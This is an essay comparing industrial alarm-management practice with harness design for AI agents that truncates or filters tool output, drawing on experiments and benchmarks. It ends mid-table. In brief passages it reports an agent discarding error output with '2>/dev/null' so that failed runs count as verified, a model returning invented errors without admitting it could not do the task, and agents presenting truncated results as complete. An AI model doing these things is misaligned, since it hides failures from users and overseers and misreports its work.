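Shelving lets operators temporarily set aside a nuisance alarm. The Directorate calls it a last resort. The shelved alarm moves to a separate list that anyone can open, and before the change takes effect, the system should ask who is responsible, the reason and the expected duration. The system can notify the operator when the time is up. In the IChemE Safety Centre's definition, which draws on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a control such as a time limit brings the alarm back. Operators may change non-critical alarms easily, but they need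 special authorisation to change critical ones.

Out-of-service status covers equipment that is shut down for maintenance or another reason. Someone has to restore the alarm when the equipment returns to use, so the same requirements for a named person, a reason and a visible record matter here.

The Directorate's distinction between suppressing an alarm and filtering it underlies all of these. A suppressed alarm disappears from the main display but stays in the detailed displays and the log, while a filtered alarm is not available anywhere. The Directorate rules out filtering because a signal that doesn't justify an interruption may still be useful. In an agent's harness, saving the full output to a file and showing the model a preview resembles suppression, and discarding the cut text resembles filtering.

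The Directorate also advises against a "silent control room" button, which mutes all alarms for a limited time during a severe upset. The button would hide the faults that made the alarms unbearable. If a site installs one anyway, safety-critical alarms must still sound. The drillers at Pryor Trust could, in effect, mute every alarm, including the safety-critical ones.

### The performance figures

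Sites measure their alarm systems against a short set of targets. These are the usual ones, as VanCamp and the IChemE Safety Centre give them:

| Measure, per operator | Target | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | One alarm in ten minutes, two at most | 144 a day, or 288 |
| Highest number in ten minutes | 10 | One a minute |
| Time in flood | Under 1% | About seven hours in a 30-day month |
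| Alarms active for over 24 hours | Under 5 | |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | At 144 a day, about seven high-priority alarms |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | From under 1% to about 5% | |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the count drops below five. The 1% target allows about seven hours of alarm floods a month. The whole upset at Milford Haven was shorter than that, so a plant could have one like it every month and still meet the target.

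Averages can also hide floods. In an example from VanCamp, a plant averaged 16.5 alarms an hour over several weeks, which is above target but not worrying. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. The plant must therefore have been in flood about 9% of the time, with more than half of its alarms arriving during those floods.

The usual argument for one alarm in ten minutes, which the IChemE Safety Centre repeats, is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading recover. Much of that time must be spent waiting for the plant to respond, when the operator is free to look at something else. If each alarm needed the operator's full attention for ten minutes, one every ten minutes would leave no time for anything else. The operator would fall behind whenever two came close together, and could never manage the two per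 ten minutes that the standards tolerate.

Committees set these targets. VanCamp, who sat on ISA's committee, writes that they rest largely on the practical experience of participating companies and that more research is needed to validate them. In Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010), David Strobhar, an engineer at the consultancy Beville Engineering and a founder of the Center for Operator Performance, an industry research consortium, said that EEMUA's rates were generally consensus estimates, which ISA essentially adopted.

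Atkinson shows how such a number can lose its caveats over time. The HSE survey included a questionnaire on how useful operators found their alarms, scored with weights that Bransby and Jenkinson called fairly arbitrary. The first edition of EEMUA 191 left out that remark and suggested a target score, noting that the target came from industrial experience, not theory. By the third edition, the note was gone and the target had become a benchmark.

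Few plants have met the targets. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that the HSE survey found five alarms in ten minutes. It also cites a later study of 37 operator consoles by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, which found an average of 2.3 and a median of 1.77. The Energy Institute's briefing prints much higher averages from the software company Matrikon: 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. These averages are best treated as rough, because the same table gives the rate for power as eight in ten minutes, while 2,000 a day works out to about 14.

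Ships are even further from meeting the standards. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, analysed engine-room alarms from 11 ships chosen from operators with good safety records. Every ship exceeded ten alarms in ten minutes, with peaks ranging from 21 to 4,691. On one cruise ship, crew members silenced many alarms without acknowledging them, which prevented those alarms from sounding again when a reading crossed the limit a second time. The crew were suppressing alarms, perhaps without meaning to, and did so without listing them, setting a time limit or giving a reason.

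### Experiments on operators and alarm rates

The HSE survey showed how many alarms operators received and what they thought of them, but not the rate at which their work begins to suffer, because nobody varied the rate. The Center for Operator Performance paid Louisiana State University to test this by varying the rate.

Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, tested 39 volunteers, mostly or entirely students, in ten scenarios each on a pipeline simulator. Alarms arrived at rates of one, two, five, ten or 20 per ten minutes. Each volunteer worked at each rate twice, once with the alarms listed in order of time and once with them grouped by priority. Response times were the same at every rate up to ten alarms per ten minutes. They were clearly worse at 20, though about 40% better with the grouped list than with the time-ordered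 one. The journal article that followed in 2015, under the same title, recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, repeated the exercise with 25 working pipeline and refinery operators, in hour-long runs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Response times differed significantly between the two highest rates. According to Chemical Processing, the operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue built up. At the highest rate an alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so responding to an hour's worth would take about 78 minutes. The operators kept up with the important alarms by neglecting the low-priority ones.

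The students' breaking point, between ten and 20 alarms in ten minutes, is not directly comparable with the operators', between 25 and 30. A third of the students' alarms were high priority, compared with 5% of the operators', so a student with ten alarms faced more high-priority ones (about 3.3) than an operator with 30 (1.5). When the operators took the students' test, they performed about the same as the students at ten alarms and were roughly twice as fast at 20.

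These results fit the limit for upsets fairly well. Ten alarms in ten minutes appears safe even for novices, and experienced people can handle more. EEMUA's rating of one alarm a minute as very likely to be unacceptable is for steady operation, so it does not contradict these results, although Strobhar thought it did. For a major upset, EEMUA rates fewer than one a minute as manageable and two or more, the rate at which the students slowed down, as hard to cope with.

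The experiments don't support the steady-state target of one alarm every ten minutes, since performance was no worse at ten times that rate. No one tested the 1% limit on floods. Operators faced 20 alarms in ten minutes with both the 80/15/5 split and an even split, but the tests were separate and differed in length, so they don't isolate the effect of the split. In Chemical Processing, Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who supervised the university's work, call the official figures conservative. They add that a rate means little unless the operator's other tasks are also stated, and their own participants had none.

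A better argument for a low steady rate is that people stop believing alarms that rarely matter. This takes weeks or months, so a session of ten minutes or an hour cannot test it. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms that arrived at 300 to 400 a day, according to the Energy Institute. That is only two or three in ten minutes, a rate the students handled without difficulty. One accident is not enough evidence to set a threshold, and the share of alarms that called for action probably mattered more than the count. Dorgo, Tandari and colleagues (2021), in *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, also point out that the usual measures count alarms without assessing their quality.

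Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a further test, of whether fewer alarms help an operator find a fault. Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant each worked through four simulated compressor failures. In two, the system raised about 250 alarms, and in the other two, state-based suppression cut these to about five. In one scenario of each pair, an automatic program also made most of the control moves. Every scenario contained a second fault, a valve that stayed open after the operator closed it, even though the screen showed it as shut. The experimenters recorded how hard the operators felt they were working and how much gas the plant burned off before the operators found the valve.

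With five alarms instead of 250, the operators reported a much lower workload, but the plant flared about the same amount of gas. The automatic program reduced both workload and flaring. The article's closing claim that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35–70% combines the results of the two techniques. With 11 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the shorter alarm list. The operators also knew in advance that some valve would fail, so they were looking for it, unlike anyone at Milford Haven. As at Milford Haven, a shorter list of alarms could not correct the display.

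## The case for cutting output before the agent reads it

Having fewer alarms lightened the ethylene-plant operators' workload but did not clearly improve their results. Developers who cut tool output expect to improve an agent's results as well as lighten its load. They argue that much of what a tool returns is irrelevant to the task, and that the excess costs money and makes the agent more likely to miss the relevant line.

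### The surplus and its price

In *A Self-Evolving Framework for Efficient Terminal Agents via Observational Context Compression*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the useful text by hand from 50 recorded runs of command-line agents to measure how much could be cut. They could remove between 24.6% and 44.1% of the prompt tokens, depending on the model. The prompts also contained instructions and the agent's own writing, so the removable share of the tool output was probably higher.

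Such text uses up both tokens and the model's attention, according to Černý (2026) in *Agentic Development / Context Window*. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes the task more neutrally, as getting the most use out of the tokens within a model's limits. People who hold this view don't think larger context windows solve the problem. QCon San Francisco's *Avoiding Prompt Debt & Other Context Failures* (2026), a conference talk abstract, warns that a million-token window has room for more bad information as well as good, and that quality falls long before the window is full. In *The State of Context Engineering*, the speaker, Breunig (2026), expects noisy instructions to remain a problem however good models get, because people still misunderstand each other too.

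Prompt caching has weakened the argument that cutting output saves money. Providers now store their processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it while that part stays unchanged. Tech Adventures in Business Central's *Context is a voting chamber* (2026) gives August prices for Claude Opus 5 of $5 per million tokens of new input, $6.25 to store them and $0.50 to reread them. At these prices, a 5,000-token log that stays in the prompt for 40 further calls costs about $1.03 without caching and about $0.13 with it. Cutting can even raise the bill when a harness shortens an old result, because the provider then has to reprocess everything after that point.

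### Ways of cutting

A length cap is the simplest method. Vercel's *Tool Output Design*, a lesson for people building their own harness, limits a file read to 500 lines, a search to 50 matches and a shell command to 5,000 characters. For shell commands it keeps the tail, because failed builds and tests usually print their errors last. But a compiler's first error often causes the later ones, so keeping only the tail can remove the original error. Keeping both ends, as the Live-SWE-agent template does, preserves errors in either place but loses the middle. Vercel accepts that a 2,000-line file takes four reads instead of one, and prefers this to a single large read that stays in context for the rest of the session.

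Pattern rules remove lines anywhere in the output based on what they contain. A rule might delete a package installer's progress messages and keep any line with the word "error". Rules can preserve exact text in the middle of a log, but someone has to write them for each kind of command, and they can fail if the wording of its output changes. Some developers train a model to filter the output instead.

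Observation masking and summarising are both applied to the history. *CORVUS* (2026) lists unnecessary, duplicate and stale text as worth removing. The effects of masking vary with the model's strength. In summarising, a language model rewrites the text, which can make it much shorter but may not preserve the exact file path or test name that the agent needs.

In a small experiment by the programming site indepth.dev, the effect of cutting output depended on which results were cut. An agent had to fix a bug, with three runs for each method. When a cap kept only the first 500 characters of every result, all three runs failed, at about six times the cost of sending everything. The cap hid the relevant code, and the tools gave the agent no way to request the rest. All three runs succeeded when the same cap applied only to results older than the latest three. Three runs are too few to establish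 a success rate, as the site points out, but they show that capping output can cost more than sending it in full.

A 2024 experiment with SWE-agent suggests that agents do best when they see a moderate amount of a file at a time. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, who built SWE-agent, tested versions of its file viewer with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 software repairs. The agent solved 18.0% of them when the viewer showed 100 lines, 14.3% when it showed 30 lines, and 12.7% when it showed whole files. It also solved more when it kept only the last five tool outputs than when it kept the full history (18.0% versus 15.0%). The difference between the two history settings is nine repairs, which could easily be luck, and the model is now more than two years old.

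### How extra text affects a model's answers

The case for cutting output depends mostly on evidence that models do worse with long inputs. *Context Rot* (2025), published by Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, tested 18 models. In one test, the models answered 306 questions about past conversations, reading either the full record (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant passages (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with only the relevant passages. The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they often declined to answer when given the full record, though users can at least see that kind of error.

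The comparison flatters filtering, because people had already labelled the relevant passages. A harness has no such labels when a command returns.

Chroma's test of distractors is closer to an agent's situation. Models had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate in a long text that also contained, for example, advice from a college professor. Adding one such distractor lowered accuracy and adding four lowered it further, especially in longer inputs. Accuracy also fell faster with length when the question and answer were worded less similarly. Both conditions are common in tool output, where harmless warnings resemble the real one and the line that explains a failure may share no words with the task.

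A longer prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can find the right text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put a problem at the start of a prompt, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy still fell when they replaced the essays with blank spaces, and when they blocked the model from attending to the filler at all. Larger models of the time lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost seven points on school mathematics and nothing on simple sums, and Gemini 2.0 gained six points on the mathematics.

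Du and colleagues' remedy was to have the model copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from the copy alone. At a length of about 26,000 tokens, this raised a small Mistral model's score on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The result supports working from a short text, although the model had to read the long text first to make the copy.

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested models on real tool results, such as lists of hotels and flight seats. As the results grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large, the worst-affected model. Answers near the end of a result were easier to find. But when models wrote a short program to extract the answer, they did best with the full result in the prompt, second best with a condensed result, and worst with only a description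 of the format.

Other studies disagree about whether a fact's position in the text matters. *Context Rot* found no notable effect of position in its basic search test. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped to nearly 50% on inferences from facts in the middle of the text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly from anywhere. These results are too inconsistent to justify always keeping the tail of tool output on the grounds that models generally attend best to the end.

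Plain retrieval has improved quickly since then. One hard test hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. In September Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens, and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000. So for the best models, trouble finding a requested passage is no longer much of a reason to cut output.

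### Detecting errors in long text

An agent reading a log usually has a harder job than the models in those tests, because nobody has told it what to look for. Tests of error detection are fewer and mostly use weaker models, but they show larger losses.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, planted one faulty transaction in a bank log, or one bug in code, and varied the amount of text around it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) measured error detection in financial documents by F1, a score that falls when a model misses errors or flags correct text. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of a set of academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them.

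| Test | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty transaction, Qwen3-4B (Bansal and colleagues) | 36% at 512 tokens | 1% at 9,560 tokens |
| Code bug, Qwen3-4B (Bansal and colleagues) | 50% at 512 tokens | 10% at 10,000 tokens |
| Financial documents, F1 (*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*) | 60% for industry reports | 10% for bond prospectuses |
| Planted errors in papers (Parekh and colleagues) | 60% in two batches, of three and seven papers | 2.8% in six batches of eight papers |

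The last row is weak evidence about length. The model found 15 of the 21 errors planted in the batch of seven papers, but only four of the 144 planted in the six batches of eight. One extra paper per batch can hardly account for that difference. The model had to fetch the papers from web addresses and may never have received many of them, a problem Parekh and colleagues acknowledge. Their more useful finding is that the model never reported a difficulty. It returned neat tables of invented errors that resembled the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel".

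The financial comparison also mixes length with document type, since it compares bond prospectuses with industry reports. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) provides a somewhat cleaner check, finding that GPT-4o was generally worse at detecting errors in longer answers and worst at detecting those in the middle.

Bansal and colleagues explain their result by the way a model divides its attention. In each attention layer the model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If at least *m* other tokens score within Δ of the important one, its share *α* can be no larger than

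*α* ≤ 1 / (1 + *m*·*e*^(−Δ))

With Δ = 3, the important token's share is at most about 50% when there are 20 such rivals and 9% when there are 200. To keep its share, the token must outscore the rest by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the length. In the bank logs, the measured share on the faulty transaction fell from 0.46 to 0.04 between the shortest and longest versions. Letting the model reason at length before it answered helped with short logs but hardly at all with long ones.

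The theory supports removing text that resembles the target but doesn't provide a way to do so. Any line of the bank log could be wrong, so a filter that kept only the suspicious ones would have to check the arithmetic itself. The code test is more favourable to cutting, because the model also received a description of the bug, which a search could have used to narrow down the files. Qwen3-4B is a very small model, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to the best agents of late 2026, although the need to check every line remains.

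### Longer runs and shorter histories

Agents also fail more on longer tasks, but accumulated text isn't necessarily the cause. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, use "context rot" only for cases where accumulated text makes later work harder. Even without context rot, an agent that has a 95% chance of completing each stage will finish a 20-stage task only 36% of the time. They propose predicting full-task success from matched short stages, then taking the logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the actual rate. If the agent actually finished 30% of its tasks, the result would be ln(0.36/0.30), or about 0.18, but the cause of the gap would still be unknown.

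*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark built on real software tools, found overlong outputs in roughly 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model. Most models succeeded less often in those runs. The tasks were often logically simple, such as comparing prices, so difficulty is a less likely explanation for the lower success rates. However, nobody gave the same agents the same tasks with the output cut.

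In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave agents artificial tasks such as updating account balances, and found that they did worse when their context was shortened but the number of steps stayed the same. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and 0.50 with a shortened one. Most of the models were small or old. Mittal attributes the worse performance to the removal of the agents' own earlier reasoning, so the result is stronger evidence against trimming histories than against trimming an installer's progress messages.

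### TACO and learned rules

Ren and colleagues designed TACO to remove that kind of surplus from terminal output before it enters the history. It uses pattern rules, but a language model writes and revises them as the agent works:

1. At the start of a task, TACO takes the 30 highest-ranked rules from a shared pool. The language model selects and adapts the relevant ones and may write new ones.
2. After each command, TACO looks for explicit signs of an error, such as a syntax error or an exception trace. If it finds one, it passes on the output unchanged. Otherwise it applies any rule that matches.
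3. If a long output matches no rule, the language model writes one for that type of command.
4. If the agent asks for the full output or repeats a command to recover details, TACO treats this as a complaint. It suspends the rule, and the language model writes a more cautious replacement.
5. At the end of the task, rules that worked without complaint go into the pool. A rule's rank is its confidence score multiplied by one more than the number of times it has worked.

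TACO repeats this over a whole benchmark until the top 30 rules stop changing much. It never learns whether the agent solved a task.

A rule specifies which commands it applies to, which lines to keep or remove, and how many lines to keep at the start and end of the output. In one run, installing the statistics program R printed a block of 10,071 characters, mostly "Unpacking" and "Setting up" messages, and a rule written during that run cut it to 73 characters. In another run, where an agent was taking apart a compiled program, a rule that TACO wrote at the ninth step was applied 18 times and removed 29,464 characters.

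Ren and colleagues tested TACO with six models on two versions of TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The success rate rose in all 12 comparisons, mostly by one to four percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 40.6% to 42.8% on the newer version. On four other benchmarks, TACO cut total tokens, including those it used itself, by 12% to 27%, and success rates stayed the same or rose slightly.

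Individual gains are often small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek's 2.2-point gain, for example, comes from five runs per condition and has a standard error of about 1.7. Chance is a less likely explanation for 12 improvements out of 12.

 TACO also developed its rules on the same tasks that measured its success, so it may help less on new ones.

The comparison with simpler methods, using Qwen3-Coder-480B on the newer TerminalBench, is less encouraging for cutting in general:

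| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting | 23.9% | 0% |
| 200 fixed rules, reviewed by people | 24.3% | 17.9% |
| Rules that a model wrote at the start and never revised | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| Summaries by a model | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| TACO | 25.9% | 10.8% |

Two of the four methods performed worse than leaving the output alone. The unrevised rules removed the least text but performed worst, so which lines a method removes evidently matters more than how much it removes.

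TACO's exemption for errors covers failures that produce an error message, but not those that don't. The exemption in Zhang and colleagues' masking has the same gap. In the pyflow runs, the agent would have seen the line about the missing tests only if a rule happened to keep it. Complaints from the agent are a limited safeguard, because an agent that receives a short, plausible result has little reason to ask for more.

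Ren and colleagues also used a language model to compare 200 outputs before and after cutting. It rated 96% as having kept any critical information, but they had instructed it to pass outputs that contained none to begin with, so the figure doesn't measure how often TACO keeps a critical line when there is one. They checked the eight suspected losses by hand and found that only one had affected the agent, which then requested the full text. Across the six models, TACO turned 21 failed tasks into successes and nine successes into failures.

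### Operators' limits and agents' limits

An operator has limited time to respond, and alarms queue up when they arrive faster than the operator can handle them. The plant keeps changing while the operator thinks, and an alarm that has left the screen remains only in a log or in the operator's memory.

Most agents have no such queue. A command's output waits until the model has read it, and the model can attend to its whole context again at every step. The numerical alarm-rate thresholds therefore don't apply to these agents, because ten alarms in ten minutes has no equivalent in tokens and an agent editing files doesn't have to wait for a plant to recover. An agent managing a live system is an exception, since the system can deteriorate while the agent reads.

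The concern that frequent useless alarms teach people to ignore alarms applies only partly to agents, because an agent usually starts each task with no memory of the last one. Within a single run, though, it could conceivably start to discount a repeated warning.

The reason for cutting output that applies best to agents is that irrelevant signals compete with the relevant one. The evidence on distractors and divided attention suggests that their similarity to the relevant signal matters as well as their volume, so 200 harmless warnings might hide a real one better than 10,000 lines of installation messages. A limit on length alone would not account for similarity, much as a count of alarms does not measure their quality.

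The other reason to cut output, for both alarm systems and agents, is limited space. At Milford Haven, new alarms pushed old ones off the screen. Similarly, when an agent's context window fills up, the harness has to drop or compress something. Cutting surplus text early delays this, but it is a reason to cut only when space is short, which it never was in Sehgal and colleagues' runs.

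## The case for giving the agent everything

When there is room for the full output, the main objection to filtering it is that the filter can remove the only sign that something went wrong. The agent then reasons as if it had the complete record. *Silent Tool Truncation* (2026), a developer's essay on tianpan.co, points out that an ordinary program stops with an error when it receives half a JSON file, whereas a language model answers from the half it has, and its answer looks complete.

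Ordinary tests rarely catch failures caused by truncated tool output, because a test that only checks whether the agent produced an answer will still pass. Catching them requires a test whose right answer depends on the text that was cut off. According to tianpan.co, most teams probably think of writing one only after their first incident.

Few people argue that an agent should always get the whole output, and even tianpan.co accepts that harnesses need limits. In practice, supporters argue that whole output should be the default, and that anyone who shortens it should show that the saving is worth the risk of hiding errors.

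### One line in a 1,200-line log

Suppose a nightly job loads customer orders into a database and writes a 1,200-line log. Line 340 reads "3,112 rows skipped" and the last line reads "completed". An agent has to find out whether the load worked, but its harness passes on at most 200 lines.

| What the agent receives | Lines | Skipped rows shown? | "Completed" shown? | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
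| The full log | 1–1,200 | Yes | Yes | The job left rows out, if the agent notices the line |
| The first 200 lines | 1–200 | No | No | Unclear, since the job may have crashed |
| The last 200 lines | 1,001–1,200 | No | Yes | The load worked |
| 100 lines from each end | 1–100 and 1,101–1,200 | No | Yes | The load worked |
| A search for "error" | None | No | No | There were no errors |

Keeping the first 200 lines does the least harm here, because the missing ending gives the agent a reason to look further.

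Keeping only the end of the output works for a job that stops at its error. But a job that skips bad rows and continues records the problem when it happens, and in this case 860 more lines follow. To include line 340, a cap that keeps only the end would have to allow 861 lines, and one split evenly between the start and the end would have to allow 680.

The search fails because line 340 doesn't contain the word "error". A search for "skipped" would have found it, but the agent would have had to guess that rows might be skipped. The empty result is ambiguous, as FirstEnergy's silent alarms were in 2003.

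The whole log comes to 18,000 tokens, at 15 tokens a line. Reading it and keeping it in the prompt for 40 further calls costs about 47 cents at August's prices for Claude Opus 5, with caching, compared with 8 cents for 200 lines. Someone who favours whole output would say that saving 39 cents doesn't justify the risk of losing 3,112 orders. The agent might still overlook line 340 in the full log, as small models overlooked the faulty transaction in a long bank log.

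### How a pipe replaces the exit status

Shortening output at the command line can also hide the exit code. Take an agent that runs

`pytest tests | tail -n 20`

The pipe (`|`) sends the output of pytest, a Python testing program, into `tail`. According to *Pipelines*, a page in GNU's Bash manual, a pipeline's exit status is normally that of its last command. `tail` succeeds as long as it can print its 20 lines, so the pipeline returns zero even if every test failed. The agent may still see the failures in those 20 lines.

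The pyflow runs lost their exit codes in this way. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that Claude Haiku also threw away the error message in 16 of its 38 pyflow runs with the outdated instruction. It did so by adding `2>/dev/null`, which discards whatever a program writes to its error channel. They point out that such a run would count as verified under any measure that treats every test command as a check.

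With Bash's `pipefail` option on, a pipeline returns the status of the rightmost command that failed, or zero if all of them succeeded. If three piped commands exit with 2, 1 and 0, the pipeline returns 0 without `pipefail` and 1 with it. A failed test run piped into `tail` would therefore count as a failure. The option preserves the failure status but can't bring back text that the agent discarded. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest it as a safeguard but did not test it.

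CLI Agent Spec, a guide to command-line tools for agents, gives an example where the loss leads to a false belief. An agent requests a list of users and pipes the response into `jq`, a program that extracts fields from JSON. The service has received too many requests too quickly, so it returns an error instead of the list. `jq` finds no users in the error, prints nothing and exits with code zero, which signals success, so the agent concludes that no users exist.

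`pipefail` can also cause false alarms, as maflcko (2026), in *ci*, found when proposing it for the test scripts of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software. The option caught some failures that the scripts had silently ignored, but it also made harmless steps fail. One involved `grep`, a search command that returns a failure code when it finds no match, even if no match is the expected result. Another involved `head`, which can stop reading early and leave the program before it unable to finish writing. `tail` avoids the problem with `head` because it reads its input to the end, so `pipefail` is an improvement with little downside for test commands piped into `tail`.

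An agent can't rely on the option being on, or even available. The shell tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* runs commands through `/bin/sh`, which on some computers is a simpler shell than Bash. The mistake isn't limited to agents. It can also make automated software builds pass when they should fail, a problem Atlassian addresses in its support page *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure*.

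A harness can lose output even when nobody has asked it to shorten anything. *The Silent Data Loss Bug in Agent Shell Tooling* describes a shell tool that printed a marker after each command to show where its output ended. If the output didn't end with a line break, its last line ran into the marker, and the tool dropped both. Most commands' output ends with a line break, so the fault was rare and hard to find.

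### Fewer tokens but a higher bill

Shortening tool output can raise an agent's costs. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, tested the effect on cost with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their main campaign covered 2,908 runs on 103 tasks and compared the plain agent with versions that used different shortening tools. The most aggressive tool, their own RTK-ML, grouped and ranked search results before the model read them. It cut tool output by 38.4%, from an estimated 5.62 million tokens to 3.46 million, but raised the bill by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%).

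Tool output accounted for about 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could save only about 1.3%. Most of the money went on the harness's own instructions and tool descriptions, which the provider reprocesses or rereads at every call. Agents with RTK-ML also made their first edit almost one turn later on average, repeated more searches, and spent more on diagnosis and testing. The extra spending was roughly four times what they had saved while searching. Weinberger and Hozez do not claim to have shown that missing text caused the extra work.

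These tasks were short, at about 4.5 turns each, and tool output made up 3.5% of the text. In Zhang and colleagues' search agents, it made up over 85%, so there was far more to save. Weinberger and Hozez also examined 41 interactive sessions with developers, where the text a tool could shorten accounted for roughly 30% of the estimated cost. They did not measure whether shortening it would save money.

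The main campaign found no loss of success, with agents completing 97.5% of runs with RTK-ML and 96.2% without it. RTK-ML removed more than a third of tool output overall, but the reduction came from a few tasks. Of 100 tasks run with Claude Haiku 4.5, 87 had their output shortened by less than 0.1%. In most tasks, agents therefore received nearly the same text with and without RTK-ML, so the result doesn't show that a third of tool output is dispensable.

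In an earlier campaign, though, success fell to 93.3% with the filter on, against 100% for every other version, while tool output fell by 40.3%. In all four genuine failures, the agent had piped its search results into a counting command, for example to find which file had the most matches. A search normally prints each match on its own line, starting with the file name, and the command counts the names. The filter had replaced those lines with a ranked summary, so the command counted pieces of the summary. One result contained "src/8" instead of a file name, and no step in any of the failures returned an error.

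The model in these runs saw only the final count, not the filtered text, so it could not read the search results carefully. Weinberger and Hozez fixed the fault by not filtering output that another program would read. In later campaigns, this exempted 30% to 42% of the searches that the filter would otherwise have changed.

They also compared full and compressed text on 29 repairs to programs in the Go language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a single attempt at each and could not look anything up. When it also had exact excerpts from the relevant files, it solved five repairs with the full text and two with the compressed text. Both of the two were among the five, so three repairs favoured the full text and none favoured compression. If compression made no difference, each of those three would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all three landing on the same side is

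*p* = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

Chance alone could easily produce such an even result. Getting *p* below 0.05 would take six out of six repairs on the same side.

Compression had a clearer effect on whether the edits could be applied. In a related test of 40 repairs that left out the exact excerpts, 27 edits worked with the full text and 15 with the compressed text. The edit format required the model to quote the existing code character for character, and compression had changed or removed the code it needed to quote. However, an agent with tools would normally get an error and reread the file, so a test that allows only one attempt overstates the harm.

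A filter can save many tokens while removing information the agent needs. On 24 recorded outputs, a rule for shortening pytest output saved 31.9% of the tokens but kept only 56.1% of the markers that Weinberger and Hozez had identified as necessary, and it dropped lines that traced the error. After they rewrote the rule to prioritize those lines, it kept 99.2% of the markers and saved 15.3% of the tokens, about half as much as before. They did not test whether agents fixed more bugs as a result.

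Weinberger and Hozez don't conclude that agents should receive everything. They recommend preserving test output and error traces, shortening repetitive search results, and never changing text that another program will read.

### Quiet losses in scientific databases

Outside such experiments, the tool itself may return incomplete text to an agent. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) used ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents, to look for silent failures, which are calls that appear to succeed but return incomplete or altered information without warning. A language model compared each database's documentation, website and programming interface (API) to find possible gaps, and an agent then answered questions designed to expose them. Singh and colleagues checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 silent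 failures.

Of the 91, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences. In some cases, the results were simply truncated. EMDB, a database of electron-microscopy structures, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000, less than 2% of them. CTIS, the European Union's register of clinical trials, returns results in pages, and the agent misjudged whether it had them all.

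The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, comes closer to a filter in a harness. The API returns scores for each genome's completeness, contamination and overall quality, but the wrapper leaves them out. An agent that receives a contaminated genome through the wrapper sees nothing wrong with it, and nothing in the output suggests that a quality score exists.

Singh and colleagues observed that the agent generally reported loud failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a result might be truncated. This can lead to what they call "silent amplification", in which an agent presents a partial result as complete. They don't report how often the agent disclosed each kind of problem.

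The tests targeted suspected gaps, so the 91 failures in 198 cases don't give a general failure rate of 46%. The agent also ran on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might have flagged 1,000 results as a suspiciously round number. The 25 wrapper failures are the most relevant to whether tool output should be cut or left whole, because a developer could fix many of them by passing on everything the API returns. This would not fix the 52 failures in the API, where the information was already missing.

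### Quiet losses in a working assistant

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a single system over a longer period, a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner through a messaging app. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents, lasting between 13 hours and 60 days, in which something failed while every automatic check showed the system as healthy.

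| Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or an app behaves unexpectedly | 1 | The messaging app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
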